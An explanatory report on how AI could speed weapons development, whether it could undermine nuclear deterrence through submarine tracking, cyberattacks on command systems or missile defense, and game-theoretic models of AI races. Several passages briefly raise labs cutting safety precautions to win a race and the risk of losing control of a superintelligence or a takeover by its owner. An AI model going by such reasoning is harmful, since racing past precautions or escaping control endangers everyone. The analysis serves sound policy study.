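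Lessons one army learns in this way can reach others. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by serving as testing grounds. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. Cheap weapons can also spread fast. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. But so far such groups have gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI, so the cartel attacks are evidence about the spread of drones more than the spread of AI.

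### Software flaws

AI has sped up discovery most clearly in the search for software flaws. This work needs no factory, and an AI system can test an idea in seconds by running the program. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA reported that these systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. AI models have become much better at this work since then.

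Delays in building warheads are no reason to expect similar delays in cyberwarfare, because a flaw that gives an attacker access to a computer is already close to a usable weapon. Most of the slow work is in defense, where people have to check each report, write a repair and get every user to install it. Even in DARPA's contest, the systems repaired only 43 of the 54 planted flaws. An attack on a military network may also take a long time to prepare, especially if the network is cut off from the internet.

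### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider it more likely than not that a century's progress will happen in a decade. To illustrate the pace, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade, which puts the first test of an atomic bomb about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

Their calculation uses a standard economic model in which the growth rate of technology is

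*α* × *S*⁰·⁷⁵ / *A*²·⁴

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and *α* is a constant. The exponent on *S* is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number speeds up progress by only about 68 percent. Dividing by *A*²·⁴ accounts for new ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

Over the past century, research effort grew by about 4 percent a year, which in this model produces steady progress of 1.25 percent a year. To make progress ten times faster, research effort would first have to jump about 21-fold, then grow by 40 percent a year to keep up the pace as ideas became harder to find. Over a decade, research effort would increase about 620-fold in total.

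MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would easily exceed this. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which would bring more than 300 years of progress. This depends on several assumptions:

- The decade starts when AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within 20 years and perhaps much sooner.
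- AI can replace human researchers in almost all of their mental work.
- Countries keep expanding AI without agreeing to slow down.
- Shortages of laboratories and the time that experiments take do not cancel out most of the gain.

The assumption about experiments is the most doubtful for weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold. They argue that AI could plan each experiment very carefully, replace some experiments with simulations, and learn more from old data. The Department of Energy's plan to search its nuclear archive is a small example of the last.

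But the result depends on the model. In a footnote, they consider a version in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times faster, even if ideas never get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, the figure could fall below ten, and they accept that the case is then no longer clear.

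The forecast is also for average progress across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century of progress could come mainly from areas such as mathematics and computer science, with none in medicine or high-energy physics. Codebreaking, hacking and the software that controls drones might therefore make a century of progress while engines and warheads advanced much less.

Genesis has a far more modest goal. If scientific productivity rose steadily to double its starting level over ten years, the decade would produce only about 15 years' worth of research at the old pace. So far, the evidence from weapons programs fits a moderate speedup better than a tenfold one. But neither Genesis's goal nor Aires Tide refutes the forecast, because today's AI cannot do everything that human researchers do.

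### Why faster design is not enough

The slowest stages of a weapons program limit how much AI can speed it up. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, including two years of design. If AI makes design ten times faster, that stage takes 0.2 years and the whole program takes 8.2, a saving of 18 percent. Even if design took no time at all, the other work would still take eight years.

The table extends the example with invented figures for the other stages: one year of research, three of testing, three of preparing and starting production, and one of fielding and training.

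| What AI speeds up | Length of the program |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years |
| Design, tenfold | 8.2 years |
| Research and design, tenfold | 7.3 years |
| Research and design tenfold, testing twofold | 5.8 years |
| Research and design tenfold, testing and production twofold | 4.3 years |
| Everything except fielding and training, tenfold | 1.9 years |

Doubling the speed of testing and production saves more time (three years) than making research and design ten times faster. In the last row, fielding and training take up more than half of the remaining time, so the army becomes the main source of delay.

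In practice, the stages of weapons development overlap, and a design that is easier to test and build can shorten the later ones. Faster design can also improve a weapon without making it arrive sooner, because engineers can compare a hundred versions in the time they once needed for ten. The example is least useful for weapons that are mostly software. An army that already has 10,000 drones can install a better program for steering them without waiting for a new factory.

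### What automated factories would change

Robots that could do almost all physical work would remove much of the production bottleneck. Factories would build more factories without waiting for human workers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion.

If an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of all such factories are making copies, the total grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles about every two and a half. After ten years, there would be about 16 factories for every original one. Growth might be faster still. By one estimate, a $100,000 robot doing work worth $250,000 a year would pay for itself in less than six months, and output might eventually double every few months.

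Faster economic growth would affect an arms race by letting countries build more weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a nuclear war would be more destructive if the world's economy had made a thousand times more warheads. They also worry that authoritarian countries could pull ahead by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules.

The start would probably be slow, since people would have to build the first capable robots. Two and a half years is also a long time in a race that some people expect to end within months. Permits could cause delays too, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to face heavy pressure to waive them. Pit production is a poor place to start, because mistakes with plutonium are dangerous and the equipment is specialized. Drones and simple missiles seem much easier.

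### How faster development could affect a race

Faster development would give rivals less warning. If a weapon takes 12 years to develop and a rival discovers the program halfway through, the rival has six years to respond. If it takes four years, the rival has two. The rival may also be able to develop a response faster, but its legislature still has to agree on a budget and its diplomats need time to negotiate.

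MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technological progress to living through the past century's technological changes while awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

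Estimates of a rival's strength would go out of date sooner, as would stolen AI models. Flexible factories would make the problem worse, because a plant that makes delivery robots this month might make drones the next. Leaders who can't trust their estimates may plan for the worst, as American leaders did during the supposed missile gap.

Old arsenals could also lose value, as earlier fleets did when the battleship *Dreadnought* appeared in 1906. If a program that starts today takes the average 12 years, its weapon will arrive in 2038 and face whatever a rival has invented by then. A country far behind in older weapons might welcome the change because it could compete on more equal terms, while a country with a large arsenal might feel it has to start again even before anyone has overtaken it.

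Williams argues that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, not an arms race, and that the ability to field specialized nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new ones. This is plausible up to a point. A surprise weapon is worth less if the other side can soon respond to it, and a country that can build quickly has less need to build in advance. But Russia and China can see the American capacity without knowing how the United States will use it, which is the security dilemma again. If they respond by building the same capacity, the rivals will be racing to be able to arm quickly, even if none of them has yet added a warhead.

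## Technical analysis of whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A lead in AI would be a decisive strategic advantage only if it could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. Otherwise the rival could still destroy the leader's cities, so falling behind in AI would not mean being conquered. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that both the risks and the stakes of AI competition depend on whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence.

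In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive. To defeat it, AI would have to enable either a disarming first strike, which destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, or a near-perfect defense against nuclear attack. Fearon considers both unlikely, even with superintelligence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

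### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side usually won. A serious crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise that risk, so the outcome depends at least as much on who cares more as on who is stronger.

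Suppose a country gains *V* if its rival backs down, loses *C* if there is a nuclear war, and runs a risk *r* of war by holding firm. Holding firm is worth (1 − *r*)*V* − *rC*, which beats giving in as long as *r* is below *V*/(*V* + *C*). A government that considers being conquered as bad as nuclear war will accept a risk of up to 50 percent. An attacker for whom the conquest is worth a hundredth of what the war would cost will accept about 1 percent. Doubling the attacker's army changes neither number. But if the attacker believed that its own survival was also at stake, it would accept a much higher risk, which is one reason it is dangerous to believe that the stakes are binary.

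Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. His main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea, but it can't safely invade and has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

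North Korea is an imperfect example of nuclear deterrence. Seoul, the South Korean capital, is close enough to the border for North Korea to devastate it with conventional weapons, as Fearon acknowledges, and that alone would discourage an invasion. He also accepts that AI could help a country seize territory its rival cares less about, or disable American forces early in a war over Taiwan. A country that comes second in AI could therefore still suffer significant losses.

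### Destroying everything at once

A disarming strike has to succeed against several kinds of weapon within minutes. According to Pimpale, the attacker must destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and missile silo, stop the rival from launching its missiles when it detects the attack, and then intercept whatever is left. Fearon adds bombers, which can stay in the air, and hidden stocks of warheads to the list of targets.

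Even a low failure rate would ruin such a plan. The table shows the chance of destroying every target, assuming the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one and the outcomes are independent.

| Chance of destroying each target | All 5 | All 10 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that found nine out of ten submarines could still lose most of its large cities. In reality the outcomes would not be independent, because a sensor that can find one submarine may be able to find them all, and one software error could spoil the whole attack. This dependence could make the odds better or worse than in the table, and it makes them harder to know.

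An attacker could not test a full first strike in advance. Engineers can learn from an air traffic system's mistakes because it runs every day, but a first strike happens once, against an enemy that has hidden as much as it can. The attacker could check parts of the plan, for example by tracking submarines for years and seeing whether they return to port when expected, but not whether thousands of sensors, missiles and computers would all work together on the day. Fearon argues that even a very intelligent AI could not show that its estimate of success was reliable. Lalwani makes the same point by imagining a president who would have to risk the country on advisers' claim that an AI system knows with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are.

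More accurate missiles could also lead leaders to consider attacks on nuclear silos that they would otherwise reject because of the death toll. Cold War planners needed large warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, and the fallout would have killed millions of people. Pimpale thinks missiles accurate to within a few meters could carry much smaller warheads and reduce the death toll to tens of thousands.

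### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, and sound bends and fades into the noise of waves and shipping. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

Pimpale describes how a country with a large lead in AI might find hidden nuclear-armed submarines. A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in some conditions. Other satellites could use pulses of light to find even stationary submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The parts of this system exist or are in development, and AI would make it cheap enough to build on a global scale.

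Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. The study examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI that processes data from passive sonar (listening devices that emit no sound) improved detection, and only gradually. By contrast, a 2020 study described in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) concluded that the submarines' advantages were likely to disappear within about 30 years. Sanchez's study deserves more weight because it is newer and covers the space-based sensors on which Pimpale's plan depends, though it cannot rule out methods not yet invented.

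Better sensors can also protect submarines. Stefanick (2025) thinks new undersea technology is more likely to protect them than to threaten them over an extended period. Russia and China can keep their submarines near their own coasts and use drones and sensors to detect anyone following them. Ocean warming may help too, since *Climate change and military power* (2024) found that it is reducing the range of sonar in most areas.

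In August 2025, Chinese researchers described an AI system for hunting submarines that could supposedly reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent, the South China Morning Post reported. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, cautioned that this would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines' signatures. Even if the figure were right, an attacker hunting ten submarines would have a 40 percent chance of missing at least one.

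Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, but it shows that a country can take years to respond to a weakness in its forces.

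### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which seem easier to find. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so analysts have plenty of pictures to train an AI on. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could examine them much faster.

An attacker could benefit greatly from shortening the time between its last sighting of a truck and its warhead's arrival. If that delay is half an hour, a truck driving at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometers of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. Cutting the delay to ten minutes would shrink the area to about 310 square kilometers, which would take far fewer warheads to cover. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further.

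But the same geometry helps the defender, since doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Lalwani lists other countermeasures, such as netting over roads, fake launchers, and moving in short bursts at night or under cloud. In a crisis, a country could also attack the surveillance satellites. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI, so a country behind in AI could still use them.

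### The limits of more data

Military officers have long hoped that computers would let them see everything on a battlefield. In 1996, the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would soon be possible to find and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. The RAND researcher Edward Geist disputes this in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), and Stanford's Herbert Lin explains his argument in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

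Part of the problem is that information is unreliable, because sensors break and enemies plant false reports. An AI needs some way to decide which data to ignore, and it cannot work this out from the data alone, because those data might also be false.

Geist's other argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many situations could explain the same sensor readings, and a computer has to find the true one. Suppose sensors pick up 100 underwater contacts, each of which could be a submarine, a decoy or noise. There are 3¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and each new contact triples the number. A computer a billion times faster could check every combination for only about 19 more contacts in the same time. Geist concludes that the complete picture needed for a disarming strike may be out of reach for any computer.

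Lin admires the argument but notes that it applies to worst cases, and real battlefields may be easier. Lin adds that computers can find approximate answers with much less work, often by discarding unlikely combinations. The online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do because its main results concern exact methods that work for every version of a problem.

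These objections show that complexity theory doesn't prove a disarming strike impossible. But an approximate answer is less useful here than in most tasks, because missing one submarine could mean losing many cities. The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys. It can test its tricks on its own submarines, while the attacker has to guess. For this reason, Geist expects AI to be especially useful to the side that is hiding. Karadeniz (2025), a review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, highlights his idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that would confuse an enemy's view of the battlefield.

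### Attacks on command systems

A country could also block its rival's order to fire its missiles instead of destroying them. This is the hardest threat to assess, because governments keep the details of their command systems secret and AI is already very good at finding software flaws.

The US nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have bunkers about 700 meters underground, where people could survive a direct hit. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear networks more strictly from outside computers and using codes printed on paper for messages that have to travel by radio. An attacker couldn't safely test its malware on the real network, because the defender might discover the test and mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

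Even Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could take over the systems that warn of incoming missiles, but he expects AI to find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse or delay them. A short delay would matter only if the attacker could use it to destroy the defender's nuclear weapons, so cyberattacks make a first strike easier but cannot replace one.

Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders had been killed. These arrangements make it pointless to attack only the leaders, but they also mean that a mistaken submarine commander or a faulty machine could start a nuclear war.

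### Missile defense

The United States is trying to build a national missile defense called Golden Dome. President Trump first put the price at $175 billion (Hussein, 2026). In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system meeting the president's description would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That system would include 7,800 satellites armed with interceptors, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

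Those satellites could engage only ten intercontinental missiles launched at almost the same time, because they would have to hit each one within three to five minutes of launch and most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) puts the cost of the space interceptors at about $730 billion, or $73 billion for each missile they could stop. If AI made them ten times cheaper, each missile stopped would still cost $7.3 billion, far more than a rival would pay to add one. Other parts of the system would also stop some missiles, but CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The program's leader has conceded that space interceptors may be too expensive to build.

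Pimpale expects a missile shield to have to stop only the few missiles that survive a first strike, not a whole arsenal, which makes his argument stronger than it looks from these figures. But each Russian missile submarine of the newest class carries 16 missiles, so even one that escaped could fire more than the ten that CBO's satellites could engage.

The defender can also make its weapons harder to stop. Fearon suggests hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, and large numbers of decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defense could stop, apparently partly in response to American missile defenses. A desperate government could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past border controls, and that Ukraine smuggled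 drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A perfect defense against missiles might therefore leave both countries less safe, since a hidden bomb is easier to lose or steal than a missile in a silo.

### Cheaper weapons and slow countermeasures

So far the defender has the advantage, mostly because hiding is cheaper than finding. Pimpale argues that AI could give the attacker the advantage. Suppose each of the defender's retaliatory missiles costs $1 million and each interceptor the attacker needs to stop one costs $10 million. The defender can exhaust the attacker's budget by building more missiles. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the attacker can exhaust the defender's budget.

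Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. As evidence, he examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Making and launching rockets accounts for between 31 and 51 percent of their spending, and research and administration account for the rest. Even if AI eliminated research and administration costs, it would have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 percent to make the rockets ten times cheaper. Pimpale thinks much of that cut is possible because production includes a lot of office work and because components cost far more than their materials. A tenfold saving still seems optimistic without capable robots.

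Time may be a bigger problem for the defender than money. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If a rival used AI to find submarines within two years, a better submarine would arrive much too late. Decoys, netting and new patrol routes would take less time to introduce, but they might not be good enough.

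The attacker would also have to build tens of thousands of interceptors and a global network of satellites, which would take years and be visible from the ground. A lead of three or four months in AI, about what the United States has now, would probably disappear before they were finished. Deterrence is in most danger if one country gets years ahead, or if an intelligence explosion gives it years of progress in a few months. Lalwani accepts that such a sudden takeoff could change the conclusion.

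### What superintelligence could not do

Whenever someone proposes a countermeasure, someone else can reply that a superintelligence would find a way around it. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. For example, if a country isolates its command network, the reply is that the AI would brainwash the officers who run it, and if the country smuggles bombs past a perfect missile shield, the reply is that the AI would detect every smuggler.

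Fearon objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there are infinitely many threats and no way to choose between policies. Racing would not make sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy would be to destroy advanced AI research everywhere.

He therefore looks for things that no intelligence could do. An AI could not travel faster than light. If a general chose between two routes by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI could know the result beforehand, because it would lack the necessary measurements. An AI also could not predict exactly how a complex event such as a war would unfold. In the RAND paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon look for similar limits in physics and computational complexity. These limits are real, but they constrain AI only loosely. For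 instance, a submarine captain can choose a course at random, but this doesn't help if the enemy can see the submarine.

Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. People speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They are right that failing to imagine a method is only weak evidence that none exists, though it also gives no reason to think one does. They think it matters more whether people would still control such an AI.

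### When a deterrent looks weaker

A country doesn't have to lose its second strike completely for its rivals to behave differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for how large the prize must be before a first strike seems worthwhile:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of striking. If *I* is small enough to ignore and the strike has a 10 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth at least nine times the damage from retaliation to justify the strike. At 50 percent it must at least equal the damage, and at 90 percent it must be at least a ninth of it. The paper then assumes that no second strike is possible once a country controls AGI. This assumption, which Fearon disputes, makes the race look far more dangerous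 than a nuclear standoff.

Fearon doubts that many leaders would launch a planned first strike even if their chances of success improved, because they couldn't test the plan and would gain too little. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that a rival can find hidden weapons, even if false, might undermine deterrence. Such fears might also tempt a country to attack its rival's AI program.

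If AI makes a country's nuclear missiles easier to destroy, the country will most likely build more of them. For example, a country that has 300 missiles and expects 10 percent to survive an attack would have 30 left for retaliation. If its rival's better sensors cut the survival rate to 5 percent, it would need 600 missiles to keep the same 30. The rival may then build more missiles too, as in any security dilemma. When missile defenses appeared during the Cold War, the superpowers began putting several warheads on each missile, which made the defenses easier to overwhelm but also gave an attacker more warheads to aim at silos.

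A country that expects to lose its missiles on the ground may also plan to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but Pimpale notes that one fired on a low path from a submarine 2,000 kilometers away could arrive in ten minutes, and leaders would have less than that to decide whether the warning was real. Horowitz (2026) expects countries to use AI in ways that could speed up escalation mainly if they lose confidence in their second strike. By seeking an advantage, the leading country could therefore push its rival to automate the decisions it would most want people to make.

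Pimpale thinks the leading country would have no reason to sign a treaty limiting interceptors or satellites, because only the country behind would benefit. But the leading country would benefit too, since it would be safer if its rival felt able to wait before firing. As Hendrycks and colleagues observe, both superpowers realized during the Cold War that missile defenses could upset the balance between them. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting those defenses, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

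## Mathematical models of arms races and AI races

The oldest mathematical models of arms races are about whether a race stabilizes or keeps escalating. Those written for AI are mostly about when a country would accept a risk of disaster to come first.

### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who drove an ambulance in the First World War, wrote the best-known equations of an arms race. In them, a country adds arms in response to its rival's, cuts back because its own are expensive, and has some grievance that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. If the two countries are alike, each one's arms grow at the rate

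*k* × (rival's arms) − *a* × (own arms) + *g*

Here *k* is the strength of the reaction, *a* is the burden of keeping arms, and *g* is the grievance. If *k* is smaller than *a*, both arsenals settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*), where the additions and the cuts cancel out. If *a* and *g* are both 1, the arsenals settle at 2 when *k* is 0.5 and at 5 when *k* is 0.8, and they grow without limit when *k* is 1 or more.

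The same increase in *k* enlarges arsenals more in a tense rivalry, where *k* is already high, than in a calm one. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts each arsenal from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts each from 5 to 10.

AI could raise *k* in at least two ways. Because AI capabilities are hard to count, a government may prepare for the worst case. If its rival has 10 units of capability and it prepares for 15, it reacts 50% more strongly than the facts require. Extra capability may also keep its value as the total grows. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) points out that a country with a secure second strike gains little from more warheads, whereas each advance in AI could bring new abilities. AI could also lower *a*, because a discovery costs almost nothing to keep, while a battleship needs a crew and repairs. With *k* at 0.5, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.8 raises the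 arsenals from 2 to 3.3.

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Real governments can see that a race is coming and try to avoid it. Models of AI races therefore use game theory, in which each side chooses its best action given what it expects the other to do. They also include the danger, absent from Richardson's equations, that the race itself could cause a disaster for everyone.

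### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

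A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the winner. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so a team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, these effects balance when every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, every team chooses full safety. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

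The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* set to 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the weakest possible team to the strongest would.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
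| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity makes a race more dangerous whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In this case, with *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

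Information has the most surprising effect, since complete ignorance about capability is never the most dangerous case and is usually the safest. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its margin over the runner-up. With enmity at 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the table at an enmity of 0.5, but with two teams, *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk is 42 percent with public knowledge and 33 percent with private knowledge.

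These percentages come from the assumption that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are a poor guide to the actual risk, but the model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also conclude that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. But they find that information can calm a race if rivals learn that they are far apart, or intensify it if they learn that they are close.

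Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In this model, the small and visible gap between today's leading American and Chinese systems makes the race more dangerous, though unreleased systems leave some uncertainty about the size of the gap.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

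The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines whether the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by spending less on reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

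Suppose the rival holds back. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 percent to 1 − *x*, but it brings on the shared cost. It pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If its rival accelerates, a country suffers the shared harm whether or not it accelerates too, and holding back only makes it fall behind. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. The inequality determines whether it is also the best reply to a rival that doesn't.

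For example, suppose that coming first is worth 12, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 20 percent chance of being first. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 10 = 3. In the tables below, each cell gives a country's own payoff and then its rival's. With a shared cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| Shared cost of 1 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
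|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| Accelerate | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

Accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries end up with 6 although they could have had 7. With a shared cost of 5, the game changes:

| Shared cost of 5 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 7, 7 | −1, 5 |
| Accelerate | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |

In a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back and accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both stable outcomes.

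Changing the prize can have the same effect as changing the risk. Binary stakes, where first place is worth much more than second, push the game toward a prisoner's dilemma. If first place were worth 22 instead of 12, the gain from accelerating alone would rise to 6, and even a shared loss of 5 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. If second place were worth 9 instead of 2, the gain would fall to 0.9, and a shared loss of 1 would be enough to create a trust dilemma.

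In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. In their view, this would also raise the risks of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a takeover at home by whoever controlled it. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0.

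Katzke and Futerman's argument is incomplete because a decisive advantage raises both the shared danger and the value of coming first, and the outcome depends on which rises more. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They also count other dangers, including war, but don't show that the total is large enough to outweigh the value of coming first. A leader who thinks that losing to the rival would be as bad as extinction, and that the combined risk is 10 percent, would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

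Even in a trust dilemma, a country may race out of fear. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build the superintelligence.

In the second table, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 3/5 chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared cost, so with a shared cost of 30, a 10 percent chance would be enough. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections under a treaty could be far from perfect and still work, provided that both countries see the danger as very great. They expect inspectors to be able to recognize a superintelligence project by its enormous data centers,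 but concede that this would become harder if such projects needed less computing power or could spread it over many sites.

### Races with many rounds

Governments can change course as they watch each other, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a race with many rounds. Each round has a fixed chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, each country benefits from ordinary progress in AI. A country that breaks an understanding to hold back can expect its rival to accelerate permanently, so it must weigh a quick gain against many worse rounds afterward.

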